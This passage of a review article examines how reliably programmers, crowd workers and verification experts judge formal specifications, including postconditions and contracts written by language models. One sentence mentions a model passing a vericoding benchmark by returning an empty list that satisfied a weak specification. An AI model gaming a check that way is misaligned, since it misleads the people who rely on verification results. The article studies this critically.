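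| Assertion to repair | Fully repaired by hand | Fully repaired with OASIs |
|---|---|---|
| False | 6 of 14 | 15 of 15 |
| Incomplete | 0 of 14 | 5 of 15 |

The incomplete assertion was for `pop`, which removes the top element of the stack. It required only that the vacated slot be empty. Most people working by hand added that the stack must shrink by one, but none correctly required the other elements to stay the same. Readers of Z made a similar mistake when they assumed that an operation leaves unchanged anything its specification omits. Nine of the 15 OASIs users also made the assertion false at some point while trying to strengthen it.

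The comparison is biased towards the tool because OASIs was also used to help decide which repairs counted as complete. Its users could keep working until it reported no more problems, while the others had to rely on their own confidence to decide when to stop. On the other hand, because of an early setting, the tool prompted five of its users for only a partial repair of the incomplete assertion. Counterexamples probably help a good deal, but we can't tell from these figures how much.

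### When the code is the only guide

Staats and Jahangirova told their participants to assume that the program was correct. This suits regression testing, which checks that a new version still behaves like the old one. It also gives experimenters a definite answer to grade responses against. But someone reviewing a specification before trusting a program can't make that assumption, because the program may be wrong.

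In the annotated stack class that Nimmer and Ernst print, one invariant is that no occupied slot holds null, which can be true only if callers never push null. Under that rule, `top` returns null exactly when the stack is empty. Staats and colleagues had removed the preconditions, so they counted this property of `top` as incorrect. A student who accepted it may have missed the case where a caller pushes null, or may have correctly guessed how the author meant people to use the class.

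When a program has a bug, judging an invariant against the code can give the opposite answer from judging it against the documentation. Arvan and colleagues describe a statistics function whose documentation says that it returns zero when rounding would make the result negative. The code instead returned a tiny negative number for one input. Their tool inferred from tests without this input that the result is either at least zero or "not a number", which the documentation allows when there is too little data. This invariant is false for the code but correct according to the documentation, and it reveals a bug.

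In *CrowdOracles* (Pastore, Mariani and Fraser, 2013), workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared test assertions with documentation of what the programs were meant to do, and could mark the assertions as fine, wrong or impossible to judge. EvoSuite, a test generation tool, produced the assertions by recording what faulty Java programs did. If a faulty `sum` function always returned 0, for instance, EvoSuite would assert that `sum(5,3)` is 0.

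Workers who had not passed a qualifying test gave the right answer 38% of the time and spotted only 20% of the wrong assertions. A new group, who had passed a short qualifying test, gave the right answer 90% of the time on 50 assertions about Java's standard stack class and spotted 86% of the wrong ones.

Those results are far better than the results of the experiments with Daikon's invariants. The written intent is one possible reason. Two others are that the workers had already shown they could do the job, and that each assertion concerned a single run with specific values. Seeing that a new stack should be empty is much easier than judging a rule about every stack.

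Documentation also has to be clear. On seven harder assertions from two less well documented libraries, qualified workers got 69% right. They still caught 78% of the wrong assertions, but only 57% of the assertions they rejected were wrong. For one table, the documentation led people to expect a capacity of 174 when the right value was 3.

Pastore and colleagues also let the workers vote, accepting a verdict if at least 60% agreed. With 20 voters, this gave no wrong verdicts on the stack class and left 6% undecided. On the harder assertions, 33% of verdicts were wrong with five voters and 29% with 20, because most workers made the same mistake on some of them.

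## Programmers judging postconditions written by language models

Daikon can only fill in templates, whereas a language model can take a function's documentation and generate a postcondition meant to express all of it. Kaufman and Murali tested whether programmers can tell when such a postcondition is wrong. Two-thirds of their 86 participants were professional developers, and most had some experience writing assertions and using language models.

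Each participant judged up to ten postconditions for functions from HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems that OpenAI made for testing language models. The experiment used 26 of these functions, with one correct and one incorrect postcondition for each. Participants saw the function's documentation and code, one postcondition and, four times out of five, a comment explaining the postcondition in English. They said whether the postcondition correctly described what the function does, how completely it did so, and how confident they were.

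### A false postcondition that nearly everyone accepted

The function `common` should return the "sorted unique common elements for two lists". These are its two postconditions, with the variables renamed:

```
Correct:     all(x in list1 and x in list2 for x in result)
             and result == sorted(set(result))

Incorrect:   result == sorted([x for x in list1
                 if x in list2 and result.count(x) == 1])
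```

The correct postcondition requires every element of the result to be in both lists, and the result to be sorted without repeats. The incorrect one goes through the first list and keeps each element that is also in the second list and occurs once in the result. It then sorts the kept elements and requires the result to equal the sorted list.

For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function rightly returns [1]. The incorrect postcondition handles the first list like this:

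| Element of the first list | In the second list? | Occurs once in the result? | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | No |

The postcondition keeps [1, 1], which is not equal to [1], so it rejects the right answer. Only 10% of the people who saw this postcondition caught the error, while 92% of those who saw the correct one judged it correct.

The error is easy to miss because every word of the documentation seems to have a counterpart in the code. "Sorted" matches `sorted`, "common" matches `x in list2`, and "unique" seems to match `count(x) == 1`. But the count checks for repeats in the result, while the repeats that cause the problem are in the first list. The two examples in the documentation don't reveal the error either, because their first lists have no repeats and the incorrect postcondition accepts their answers.

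These percentages come from very few people, since the experiment produced about 720 usable answers on 52 postconditions, or roughly 14 per postcondition. The 10% may be one person out of ten, in which case the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 40%. This function also had the largest gap of the 26, and luck probably exaggerates the most extreme result in any set.

### Functions on which people gave the same verdict either way

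The pattern was reversed for `match_parens`, which takes two strings of brackets and reports whether joining them in some order would match every bracket. Among participants, 82% caught the incorrect postcondition, but only 18% recognised the correct one. Since participants rejected both postconditions equally often, the 82% is not a sign of skill.

The table gives acceptance rates for the five functions that Kaufman and Murali picked for a follow-up study.

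| Function | Accepted the correct postcondition | Accepted the incorrect postcondition |
|---|---|---|
| `common` | 92% | 90% |
| `match_parens` | 18% | 18% |
| `has_close_elements` | 77% | 82% |
| `any_int` | 82% | 25% |
| `choose_num` | 61% | 40% |

The top three functions were chosen because accuracy differed most between their two postconditions, which can only happen when people tend to give the same verdict on both. These functions are therefore the worst cases, but on each of them people's verdicts had almost nothing to do with whether the postcondition was correct.

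`has_close_elements` should return True if any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given limit. The paper prints a postcondition for it that looks fine at first glance:

```
not result or any(abs(a - b) < limit
    for a in numbers for b in numbers if a != b)
```

This postcondition requires that if the function returns True, the list contains two unequal numbers closer together than the limit. For the list [1, 3, 3] and a limit of 0.5, the function correctly returns True because the distance between the two 3s is 0. The postcondition rejects this answer because `a != b` compares the numbers' values instead of their positions in the list, which excludes the pair of 3s.

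People did much better on `any_int`, which should return True if three numbers are all integers and one is the sum of the other two. A participant in the follow-up study rejected the incorrect postcondition because it didn't mention integers. For the numbers 2.5, 1.5 and 1, a postcondition that checks only the sums would require True when the function returns False. A reader can find that error by comparing lists of requirements, without thinking of example numbers.

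### Accuracy, confidence and time

Across all 26 functions, participants recognised 73.9% of the correct postconditions and caught 49.0% of the incorrect ones. The odds of being right were 0.739 / 0.261 = 2.83 on a correct postcondition and 0.490 / 0.510 = 0.96 on an incorrect one, which gives an odds ratio of 2.94 when calculated from unrounded figures. Sensitivity (d′) was about 0.6 and the acceptance bias (c) about −0.3. The undergraduates who judged Daikon's invariants had a similar sensitivity.

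Participants were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Average confidence was between 3.98 and 4.14 out of 5 for both, whether the postcondition was correct or incorrect. A team could not have used these ratings to decide which postconditions to check again.

Response times were more informative.

| Postcondition | Average time for right answers | Average time for wrong answers |
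|---|---|---|
| Correct | 103 seconds | 108 seconds |
| Incorrect | 123 seconds | 97 seconds |

People who wrongly accepted an incorrect postcondition took 26 seconds less than people who caught one. The extra time may be a result of finding the error, since someone who notices a possible fault needs time to confirm it. Making everyone take longer therefore wouldn't necessarily help.

Kaufman and Murali found no evidence that accuracy depended on programming experience, Python skill, practice at writing assertions or use of language models. But each person gave so few answers that chance alone would shift individual scores by about 17 percentage points either way, enough to hide a modest benefit of experience. The participants were aged 18 to 42, and the experiment did not single out people who write formal specifications for a living.

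The researchers designed the experiment to study comments and preregistered only their hypotheses about comments. The gap between correct and incorrect postconditions surprised them, and they added an analysis of it after seeing early results. Unplanned findings are more likely to be flukes, but this one probably isn't, since the gap is large (p < 0.001) and people judging Daikon's invariants and capture-the-flag specifications showed similar gaps.

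Other unplanned analyses gave less certain results. The researchers tested several features of the postconditions without correcting for the number of tests, so the borderline results could be chance. The odds of a correct judgment were about twice as high both for postconditions that checked a value's type and for those that contained an arithmetic equality. The odds were lower for postconditions that contained an implication (odds ratio 0.69, p = 0.05), which fits what the Hertfordshire experiments found about "if". Incorrect postconditions also had slightly more complicated logic than correct ones, but that did not explain why people missed them.

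### Explanations in English

A language model that writes a postcondition will usually explain it too, and the explanation can be wrong. The experiment used four kinds of comment. For the correct postcondition of `common`, they said roughly this:

| Comment | What it says about the result |
|---|---|
| Exact | Its elements are in both lists, and it is sorted without repeats |
| Over-specified | The same, and each element occurs exactly once in both lists |
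| Under-specified | Its elements are in both lists, and it is sorted |
| Incorrect | It contains all the elements that the lists share |

The comment is a fair description of what the function should do, but it is incorrect because the postcondition doesn't check for that behavior. A reader who relies on the comment would think the postcondition includes a requirement that it lacks.

Kaufman and Murali had predicted that comments would help, depending on their quality. Overall, the comments made no significant difference, even when they were exact. A large benefit is unlikely, but the experiment could have missed one of five to ten percentage points. If the answers divided evenly among the conditions, only about 145 came without a comment.

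Under-specified comments may have made people's judgments worse. People who read them had lower odds of being right than people who read exact comments (odds ratio 0.58, p = 0.037). They were right 54% of the time, against 63% for people who had no comment, yet they were more confident (4.25 against 3.99 out of 5, p = 0.005). The accuracy result is weaker than the confidence result because it would not remain significant after a strict correction for comparing several kinds of comment.

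One plausible explanation is that some people checked the comment against the documentation without working through the postcondition itself. If one clause makes a postcondition incorrect, a comment that omits that clause can still match the documentation. However, the effect of comments did not differ detectably between correct and incorrect postconditions, which counts against this explanation.

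Comments of every kind also slowed people down. People took about 94 seconds without a comment and 115 with an exact one, but they were not significantly more accurate with the exact comment. This is another reason to doubt that extra time alone would help reviewers.

### How programmers decided

For the follow-up study, ten more programmers thought aloud while judging three incorrect and two correct postconditions each, all with exact comments. Most began with the English documentation or comment and then turned to the code. The researchers identified five ways of reaching a verdict, which people often combined:

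| Strategy | What the programmer does |
|---|---|
| Clause comparison | Checks that each requirement has a matching part in the postcondition |
| Logic walk-through | Follows step by step what the postcondition computes |
| Positive example | Tries an input and output that the postcondition accepts |
| Negative example | Tries an input and output that the postcondition rejects |
| Intuition | Goes by a general impression |

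One programmer used a negative example on `choose_num`, which returns the largest even number in a range, or −1 if there is none. For the range from 3 to 3, the function returns −1, and the programmer saw that the postcondition would reject that result.

Clause comparison works well when a requirement is missing, such as the integer requirement in `any_int`. It fails when every requirement has a matching part but one part is applied to the wrong thing. The postcondition for `common` checks that something occurs only once, but it checks the wrong list. To notice this, a reader has to trace the computation on a list with repeats.

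A negative example would show that a postcondition is incorrect, but people seldom looked for one without a reason. They used negative examples in 18 of the 29 cases where they judged a postcondition incorrect, and in 14 of those 18 they were confirming a suspicion they already had. Someone who compares the clauses and finds nothing suspicious has no such reason to look for a negative example.

Programmers relied at least partly on intuition for 12 of the 50 answers, and seven of those were wrong, compared with four of the other 38. This doesn't prove that intuition misleads people, because they may resort to it when a postcondition is too hard to work out.

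The people who thought aloud did much better than those in the main experiment. Going by the paper's totals, they caught 24 of the 30 incorrect postconditions and accepted 15 of the 20 correct ones. In the main experiment, participants caught an average of 49% of the incorrect postconditions for the same five functions. Explaining each step to a researcher may have made people more careful, or these ten may simply have been better at the task. Either way, the think-aloud study describes the reasoning of people who mostly succeeded, so it is weaker evidence of why the others made mistakes.

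### Incomplete postconditions that counted as correct

Since "incorrect" in this experiment means only "false", an incomplete postcondition counted as correct, however many wrong outputs it accepted.

The correct postcondition for `common` is incomplete. It requires every element of the result to be in both lists, but doesn't require every element that is in both lists to be in the result. A program that always returns the empty list therefore satisfies it, since an empty list has no elements to break the rule and counts as sorted and free of repeats. The incorrect postcondition has the same gap, because it keeps only elements that occur once in the result, and an empty result has none. The specification in the vericoding benchmark that a model satisfied by returning the empty list had the same flaw.

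The 92% who accepted the correct postcondition gave the right answer to the question they were asked. But if they had been approving it as the specification for a proof, they would have allowed a useless program to pass. The 49% figure, by contrast, concerns errors that a tool can often expose. Running `common` on a few random lists with repeated numbers would soon make the false postcondition fail.

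The only evidence on incomplete postconditions comes from the completeness ratings. The researchers compared the ratings of correct postconditions with an earlier measure of how many faulty versions of the function each postcondition catches. The correlation was 0.18, so the ratings accounted for only about 3% of the variation in that measure. This was statistically significant, but the test treated several hundred answers about the same 26 postconditions as independent. Participants also rated correct postconditions as slightly more complete than incorrect ones, at 2.66 against 2.35 on average.

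A correlation of 0.18 is weak support for Kaufman and Murali's conclusion that developers have an intuitive understanding of completeness. One reviewer's sense that a postcondition is complete is a poor guide to what incorrect behaviour it would allow. Averaging several reviewers' ratings might work better, because individual ratings are noisy. When Jahangirova and colleagues asked people directly whether assertions were incomplete, participants recognised only 27% of the incomplete ones.

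The narrow definition may also have lowered the scores on correct postconditions. Participants had to say whether a postcondition correctly described the function, and some may have answered "no" because it left something out. The separate question about completeness should have reduced this confusion, but the confusion may partly explain why so many people rejected the correct postcondition for `match_parens`.

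### Older models and small functions

Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023) had generated the postconditions with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for an earlier study, *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* With their best prompt, 77% of the postconditions agreed with every test. Kaufman and Murali showed participants equal numbers of correct and incorrect postconditions, so participants saw incorrect ones more often than a user of GPT-4 with that prompt would have.

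If 77 of 100 postconditions are correct, a reviewer with the participants' average accuracy would reject 20 of the correct ones and lower the share of wrong ones only from 23% to 17%.

Both models were years out of date when the experiment was published. Kaufman and Murali argue that this matters little because they were studying people, not models. They seem right about the basic difficulty of reading a postcondition, but newer models probably make fewer and different mistakes. If those are harder to see, reviewers may catch fewer than half of them.

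Every function was also short enough for one assertion to describe most of its behaviour. Kaufman and Murali expect people to do worse on longer code, and an experiment on code review supports this. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 participants to accept or reject a proposed code change. They accepted incorrect changes significantly more often when the code was more complex.

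### Whether people trust a postcondition because a model wrote it

Kaufman and Murali suggest that people may accept false postconditions because rejecting one takes more mental effort, or because they trust what an AI has written. Their experiment can't test the explanation about trust, because a language model wrote every postcondition. The capture-the-flag players also leaned towards accepting specifications, although their experiment didn't involve language models, so trust in AI can't be the only cause.

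A direct test would be to show people the same specifications attributed to different authors. Nobody seems to have done this with formal specifications, but several researchers have done it with program code.

Singh and colleagues' experiment is the most relevant because it counted wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately. They told some participants that a person had proposed the change and others that an AI had. The label had no statistically supported effect on either kind of mistake. If half the changes were incorrect, about 96 people saw an incorrect one under each label, and a difference of up to about 14 percentage points could have gone undetected. So the result rules out a very large effect of trust but not a moderate one.

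When other experiments found an effect, it was usually that people were more cautious. In *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking*, Huang, Leach and colleagues (2020) told 37 students that a man, a woman or a machine had written each proposed change. The students accepted the changes attributed to the machine slightly less often. The supposed machine was an automated repair tool that predated modern language models, so the students might react differently to a current model.

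In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026), 79 master's students and 14 professionals chose between two fixes for a security flaw. Language models had written both, but after each choice the researchers falsely said that a person had written one of them and let participants change their minds. Participants switched 17.2% of the time when told that an AI had written the fix they chose, and 6.5% of the time when told that a person had.

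The difference came entirely from the students. The professionals switched in 2 of 28 cases under each label, which is too few to show that authorship doesn't affect them. Most participants didn't mention the author when explaining their final choice. Choosing the better of two fixes also differs from deciding whether a single fix is right.

Knowing that a machine wrote something can also make people check it better. Tang, Chen and colleagues (*A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, 2024) gave 28 people faulty code written by GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, and told half of them that Copilot had written it. Those who were told repaired 58% of the bugs and reported more effort, while the others repaired 45%. The difference in repairs was barely significant (p = 0.04), with 14 people in each group. Participants could also run the code, whereas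 people judging a postcondition often only read it.

Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners reviewing human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as generated by a language model. Reviewers looked at the labelled passages for longer, by up to 60% for more complex code, but did not scan them more closely. The researchers had planted faults in the code but did not measure how many of them the reviewers found, so the experiment can't show whether the extra time helped reviewers find more of them. The labels also included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used it in their review, so believing that a model wrote the code may not be the only reason they looked longer.

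Surveys have found similar results. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), 65% of 239 practitioners said they initially trust code changes less when an AI wrote them than when a person did. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked how willing reviewers were to accept changes without further explanation once the automated checks had passed. For added tests, which resemble specifications because they state what a program should do, 81 people were less willing when an AI had written them and 39 were more willing. The question about AI always came second and mentioned additional human explanation, so the survey treats these differences as upper limits. People's reported caution may also differ from how they act when judging a plausible postcondition.

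These results suggest that people accept false postconditions more because counterexamples are hard to find than because they trust AI, since an AI label made people more wary or had no detectable effect. But programmers who have worked for months with a model that is usually right might check its postconditions less than people who see an AI label in a short experiment.

### Whether models write worse specifications than people

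People who aren't told whether a person or a language model wrote something can't always tell, even though the work itself may differ. In *ReqBrain* (2025), a study of software requirements written in ordinary English, evaluators who judged a requirement to be human-written were right only 51% of the time. In the other cases, a language model trained for the task had written it.

Code reviewers have approved human-written patches more often than AI-written ones without knowing which were which, so prejudice can't explain the difference. The technology site LeadDev reported a study in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had software maintainers review patches blind. The maintainers approved 68% of human-written patches that were known to be good, but would have rejected between half and two-thirds of the AI-written patches that had passed the automated tests, depending on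 the model.

*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared specifications written by experts with those written by six language models. Both groups wrote them for all 164 HumanEval problems in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. A specification passed if a model could prove that the specification accepted the right output in every test, and could not prove that it accepted any of ten wrong outputs.

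The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed on 28% of the problems. On the part of the test that concerns correct outputs, the most successful prover could complete the proofs for only 30% of the experts' specifications. Most of the failures may therefore come from the difficulty of the proofs rather than from bad specifications, so the 28% is not evidence that the model wrote worse specifications than the experts did.

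An experimenter could show reviewers specifications written by experts and by language models, and assign the authors' names at random, to separate the effect of the name from the effect of the writing. The experts' errors would need to be as hard to spot as the models' errors. If they were easier to spot, reviewers would seem more lenient towards the models even if the author made no difference to them.

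## Developers using contract languages and program verifiers

Kaufman and Murali's participants could only read a postcondition and think about it. Developers who use a program verifier also get a result from the tool, often within seconds. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, KeY checks Java programs against contracts in the Java Modeling Language (JML), and Frama-C similarly checks C programs. Using such tools every day might make people good at spotting wrong contracts.

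Researchers have hardly tested how reliably users of contract languages and program verifiers judge whether a specification is correct. They have mostly interviewed users about their work, or timed them on tasks in which a failed proof had already shown that something was wrong. Others have studied related skills, such as proof writing by experts (Jain, Barke and colleagues, *What's in a Proof?*) and code review (Hentschel, Hähnle and Bubel, *Can Formal Methods Improve the Efficiency of Code Reviews?*, 2016).

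### What a failed proof tells the reader

Mugnier, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Formal Verification on Software Development*, interviewed 14 experienced Dafny users. One of them supplied this method, slightly simplified here, which had baffled a less experienced user:

```
method applyDiscount(x: real, percent: real) returns (res: real)
    requires 0 <= x
    requires 0 <= percent <= 100
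    ensures  0 <= res
{
    var factor := percent / 100;
    res := x * factor;
}
```

Dafny reports that it could not prove `0 <= res` on the path to the method's exit. The postcondition is true, because the product of two non-negative numbers is never negative. But Dafny's solver has no reliable method for products of two variables, so the developer has to add a line stating this fact. The inexperienced user added a line about `factor` instead, which didn't help.

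The error message gives the location and the unproved formula, but not why the proof failed. *A New Interaction Concept for Interactive and Autoactive Program Verification* (Pfeifer, Ulbrich and Drodt, 2026) lists three possible reasons: the program is wrong, the specification is wrong or too weak, or the prover needs help. A weak contract can block the proof of code that calls the function. *What Challenges Do Developers Face When Using Verification-Aware Programming Languages?* (Oliveira, Mendes and Carreira, 2025) describes a Stack Overflow example in which a developer had forgotten to give a constructor a postcondition, so Dafny could not use what the constructor's code did.

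Once the extra line is in place, Dafny accepts `applyDiscount` and reports no further problems, although the contract is very weak. For a price of 200 and a discount of 10%, the method returns the discount, 20, instead of the discounted price, 180. A method that returned 180 would also satisfy the contract, as would one that always returned 0. Mugnier and colleagues note that a postcondition is missing, roughly that the result should be no more than `x`, but all three results satisfy that too.

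Repairing a failed proof can also introduce a new error. Pfeifer and colleagues give the example of a Java method, `zero(a, to)`, that sets the first `to` elements of an array to 0. Its precondition requires only that `to` not be negative, so the loop could run past the end of the array and the proof fails. They give the missing precondition as `to < a.length`.

That precondition is stricter than necessary, because `to <= a.length` would keep the loop in bounds. The loop stops before it reaches position `to`, so with `to = 3` it stays inside a three-element array, whose last position is 2. The paper's precondition forbids this call, so callers can't use the method to clear a whole array. But the stricter precondition also removes the error, so no message prompts anyone to look at it again.

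### Six experts who knew that something was wrong

Pfeifer and colleagues also ran a small pilot study of a new display for KeY. The usual display shows what remains to be proved in logical formulas, which can look very different from the program. The new one inserts the conditions still to be proved into the source code, in the notation the developer used.

Six verification experts, most experienced KeY users, looked for a small flaw in a program that encrypts text with a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet. The program had about 40 lines of Java and 50 lines of JML. The experts used the new display first, then used the old one on a nearly identical program with a different flaw.

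All six found both flaws. They took 9.8 minutes on average with the new display and 11.0 with the old one, even though they used the old one second, when they already knew the program. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about nine minutes faster with the new display to seven minutes slower. Pfeifer and colleagues wanted a first impression and make no strong claim about speed.

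The KeY experts found 12 of 12 flaws, compared with the 49% of incorrect postconditions that Kaufman and Murali's participants caught, but the experts knew that each program contained a flaw and had an unproved condition to start from. Someone who has just watched a proof succeed has neither advantage. The experts also had no correct programs to judge, so the pilot couldn't show how often they would raise false alarms. It measured how well people diagnose a failed proof, which is a different skill from noticing a wrong contract that verifies.

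Most of the difficulties users report are also about failed proofs. Oliveira and colleagues collected 1,420 Stack Overflow questions, most of them about Dafny and Frama-C, and used a program to group them by topic. They then surveyed 31 users, 18 of them beginners. About 65% said they struggled to design proofs that the verifier accepts, and 84% thought readable counterexamples with error messages were important. In answers to an open question, seven complaints were about poor error messages and five were about specifications and annotations.

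A survey like this can only collect difficulties that people have noticed, so it would miss a wrong contract that verified without anyone finding the mistake.

### How practitioners check their contracts

For *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025), Brugger, Denis and Müller interviewed 30 people from industry and universities who prove programs correct, and analysed 29 of the interviews. One interviewee said a successful proof isn't enough, "because you have to know that your specification is good". Interviewees checked their specifications by reading them through, or by comparing them with documentation or particular test cases. Reading them through was difficult and error-prone, and one interviewee found specifications "harder to understand than the code".

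If that were generally true, it would count against the proposal that people review specifications instead of code. But it is one person's remark, and Snook and Harrison's students understood Z about as well as Java. Brugger and colleagues' interviewees were also unusual, since 17 of the 30 helped develop the tools they used.

Seven of the 29 said it is hard to express requirements formally, and sometimes the notation can't express them at all. A Frama-C user on Stack Overflow wanted to prove that a function always returns the same result for the same arguments. According to the accepted answer, Frama-C's contract language can't express this. A reviewer who reads only the contract won't learn that the client wanted this property.

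Developers may also weaken a contract to get a proof. Five interviewees dealt with slow or failed proofs by simplifying the problem, and for one of them this meant "reducing our expectations", or removing requirements from the specification. This can be a sensible compromise if somebody records it. The finished contract does not show what its author removed, so a reviewer has to compare it with the original request to find the gap.

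Discovering a mismatch late wastes a lot of work. Some of the Dafny users Mugnier and colleagues interviewed start with the main theorem, assume the smaller facts it depends on, and prove those later. A detail found in one of the last proofs can invalidate everything before it. One participant wanted a tool that would test the program against its specification before the proof was started. Such a tool would catch contracts that the program violates, but it would miss contracts that are too weak, like the one for `applyDiscount`.

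A specification's source affects which errors it is likely to contain. Participants based their specifications on documentation, existing tests and the code itself. One warned that if the specification closely resembles the program, "you're just as likely to have a bug in your specification" as in the program. This developer therefore adds a more abstract layer that leaves out the details of the algorithm. Another condenses the main theorem into about half a page, which is short enough for a colleague to read carefully.

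Two participants who work on cryptography first write an informal specification in which words such as "MUST" and "MAY" have fixed meanings. A tool called Duvet then places each requirement as a comment next to the code, and a developer translates it into a Dafny contract. One requirement is that if the input contains an unencrypted data key, the program must attempt to encrypt it. The postcondition in a simplified version of the contract requires that if there is such a key, it is valid and the log of encryption calls is not empty.

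With the two versions side by side, a reviewer can check that every requirement has a matching clause. Kaufman and Murali's participants compared clauses in the same way, and the method has the same weakness here. In the simplified contract, an earlier encryption of some other key would also make the log non-empty.

### Who reviews the contract

Mugnier and colleagues found that testing and code review offer "rare opportunities to catch errors in formal specifications", but that verification also gives reviewers more to read. They have to look at changes to the specification and the program, and at the code that actually runs, which Dafny generates in another language such as Java.

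When reviewing changes, developers who came to software from formal methods tend to concentrate on the specification, while those who came to verification from software engineering tend to concentrate on the code that will run. A team of only software engineers may therefore give its contracts little scrutiny, even if it reviews every change. The interviews don't show how many wrong contracts either group misses, because participants described their habits and nobody checked their work.

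A team that is replacing an existing system can check its specification against the old system's behaviour. *Formally Verified Cloud Scale Authorization* describes how a team at Amazon ran the same requests through both versions and compared the answers, eventually for about 10<sup>15</sup> samples from real use, more than any human reviewer could examine. However, the comparison assumes that the old system behaves as intended, so it can't reveal an error that the old system and the specification share.

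### Tests that check the contract

Dafny users can also write tests that check a contract without running the program. *Case studies of development of verified programs with Dafny for accessibility assessment* (Faria and Abreu, 2023) gives the example of a method that divides n by d and returns the quotient q and the remainder r. Its postcondition is `q * d + r == n && r < d`. The test calls the method with 15 and 6 and asserts that the quotient is 2 and the remainder is 3.

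Dafny must prove this assertion from the contract alone, because it doesn't use a method's code when checking a call to it. It succeeds here because 2 and 3 are the only natural numbers that satisfy the contract. Without `r < d`, a quotient of 1 and a remainder of 9 would satisfy it too, so Dafny would reject the test. The method would still verify, and would still return 2 and 3 when run.

Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations*, used such tests to check contracts written by language models. In one task, a method searches an array for a value x and returns "an index where x occurs", or −1 if there is none. In different attempts, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote contracts that combined some or all of these clauses:

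1. If the result is −1, x is not in the array.
2. If the result is 0 or more, it is a position in the array that holds x.
3. The result is at least −1 and less than the length of the array.
4. If the result is 0 or more, no earlier position holds x.

One test searches for 3 in the array [3, 2, 1, 3], where both position 0 and position 3 are acceptable answers.

| Clauses in the contract | Does the program verify? | Can Dafny prove that the result is 0 or 3? | Can Dafny prove that the result is 0? |
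|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 1, 2 and 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The middle contract is right. The first is incomplete because it also allows a meaningless result such as −2. The last is a false specification because it rejects a program that returns the last position of x, even though the description allows this. The program in this example returns the first position, so it satisfies the false specification too.

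Dafny verifies the program with all three contracts, but the ordinary test exposes only the incomplete one. To expose the false one, someone has to write a test that should fail, such as an assertion that the result is 0, and notice that Dafny proves it.

Faria and colleagues examined 165 of the model's failed attempts and found seven in which the method verified but the tests exposed a weak or missing postcondition. They also compared the final contracts for all 110 programs with contracts written by experts, and found that 106 were logically equivalent. The other four passed the ordinary tests, but three had preconditions that were too weak and one had a postcondition that was too strong.

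Tests that should fail then exposed these four errors, and the model corrected them. But the researchers had already found the errors by comparing the contracts by hand, which made the tests much easier to write. A failed test is also as ambiguous as a failed proof, because Dafny often needs an extra line in the test itself, even one that just restates the contents of an array. A developer who doesn't realize this may wrongly blame a correct contract.

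### What the students' success measured

The same paper reports a small experiment with seven master's students who had used Dafny for six weeks. Each had six programs to verify, three by hand and three with an assistant that used language models to generate the contracts and other annotations. They had up to 15 minutes per program.

Students succeeded on 85.7% of the tasks with the assistant and 42.1% without it. They took 6.2 minutes on average with it and 11.1 without it. With seven students, there should have been 21 tasks in each condition. The first percentage matches 18 out of 21, but the second matches 8 out of 19, so two of the tasks done without the assistant seem to be missing from the total. Including them would put the success rate without the assistant between 38% and 48%, which hardly changes the result.

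A task counted as a success if Dafny verified the program and its tests. Faria and colleagues had written the tests so that only a correct contract would pass. The tests therefore checked the contract for the students, and a student with the assistant could succeed without reading it. With weaker tests, a student could have succeeded with a contract that allowed a result of −2. The experiment is good evidence that the assistant helps people finish proofs, but no student had to judge an incorrect contract that had passed.

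### Two ways to write the same precondition

One experiment measured how well people read contracts, but only preconditions. Dinella, Lahiri and Naik (2023), in *Program Structure Aware Precondition Generation*, compared two tools that work out which inputs a method can handle without crashing. Their own tool cuts the method's code down to the checks that matter. An earlier tool, PROVISO, builds a condition by combining comparisons between values.

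The precondition for a method that divides large integers should be that the divisor exists and isn't zero. The version cut down from the code checks only that. PROVISO's version compares the divisor's value with its sign, which the program stores as −1, 0 or 1. The two are equal when the divisor is −1, 0 or 1, so the condition needs further comparisons to single out 0. Both versions are correct, but a reader has to work through PROVISO's to see that it rules out division by zero.

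The 44 participants were students and software engineers, split evenly between the two versions. Each participant saw three of five preconditions and classified three inputs for each as legal or illegal.

| Precondition | Accuracy, cut down from code | Accuracy, PROVISO | Time, cut down from code | Time, PROVISO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (division) | 98% | 78% | 92 seconds | 309 seconds |
| 2 | 81% | 82% | 250 seconds | 82 seconds |
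| 3 | 100% | 73% | 104 seconds | 217 seconds |
| 4 | 97% | 85% | 62 seconds | 68 seconds |
| 5 | 69% | 81% | 246 seconds | 348 seconds |
| Average | 89% | 80% | 151 seconds | 205 seconds |

PROVISO's five results average 79.71% accuracy, as the paper's main text reports, although its introduction gives 75.71%. After the usual correction for guessing between two options, the averages become 78% and, for PROVISO, 59%.

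The new tool's advantage came mainly from the first and third preconditions. Its versions of the second and fifth call another method and treat the input as illegal if that call crashes. These look like ordinary code, but readers have to work out when the other method crashes, so familiar syntax alone doesn't make a precondition easy to apply. The study used only five preconditions, all from one library, and a different selection could easily have produced a larger or smaller average difference.

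Dinella and colleagues also excluded anyone who ever answered "Don't Know", and don't report how many people they excluded. The remaining participants were probably better or more confident than average, so the accuracy figures may be too high. If more people answered "Don't Know" on PROVISO's versions, the exclusion would also have hidden part of the difference between the tools.

Every precondition in the experiment was correct. Participants also received the inputs, as in the questions about single LTL traces, so they didn't have to think of a revealing one, such as a zero divisor.

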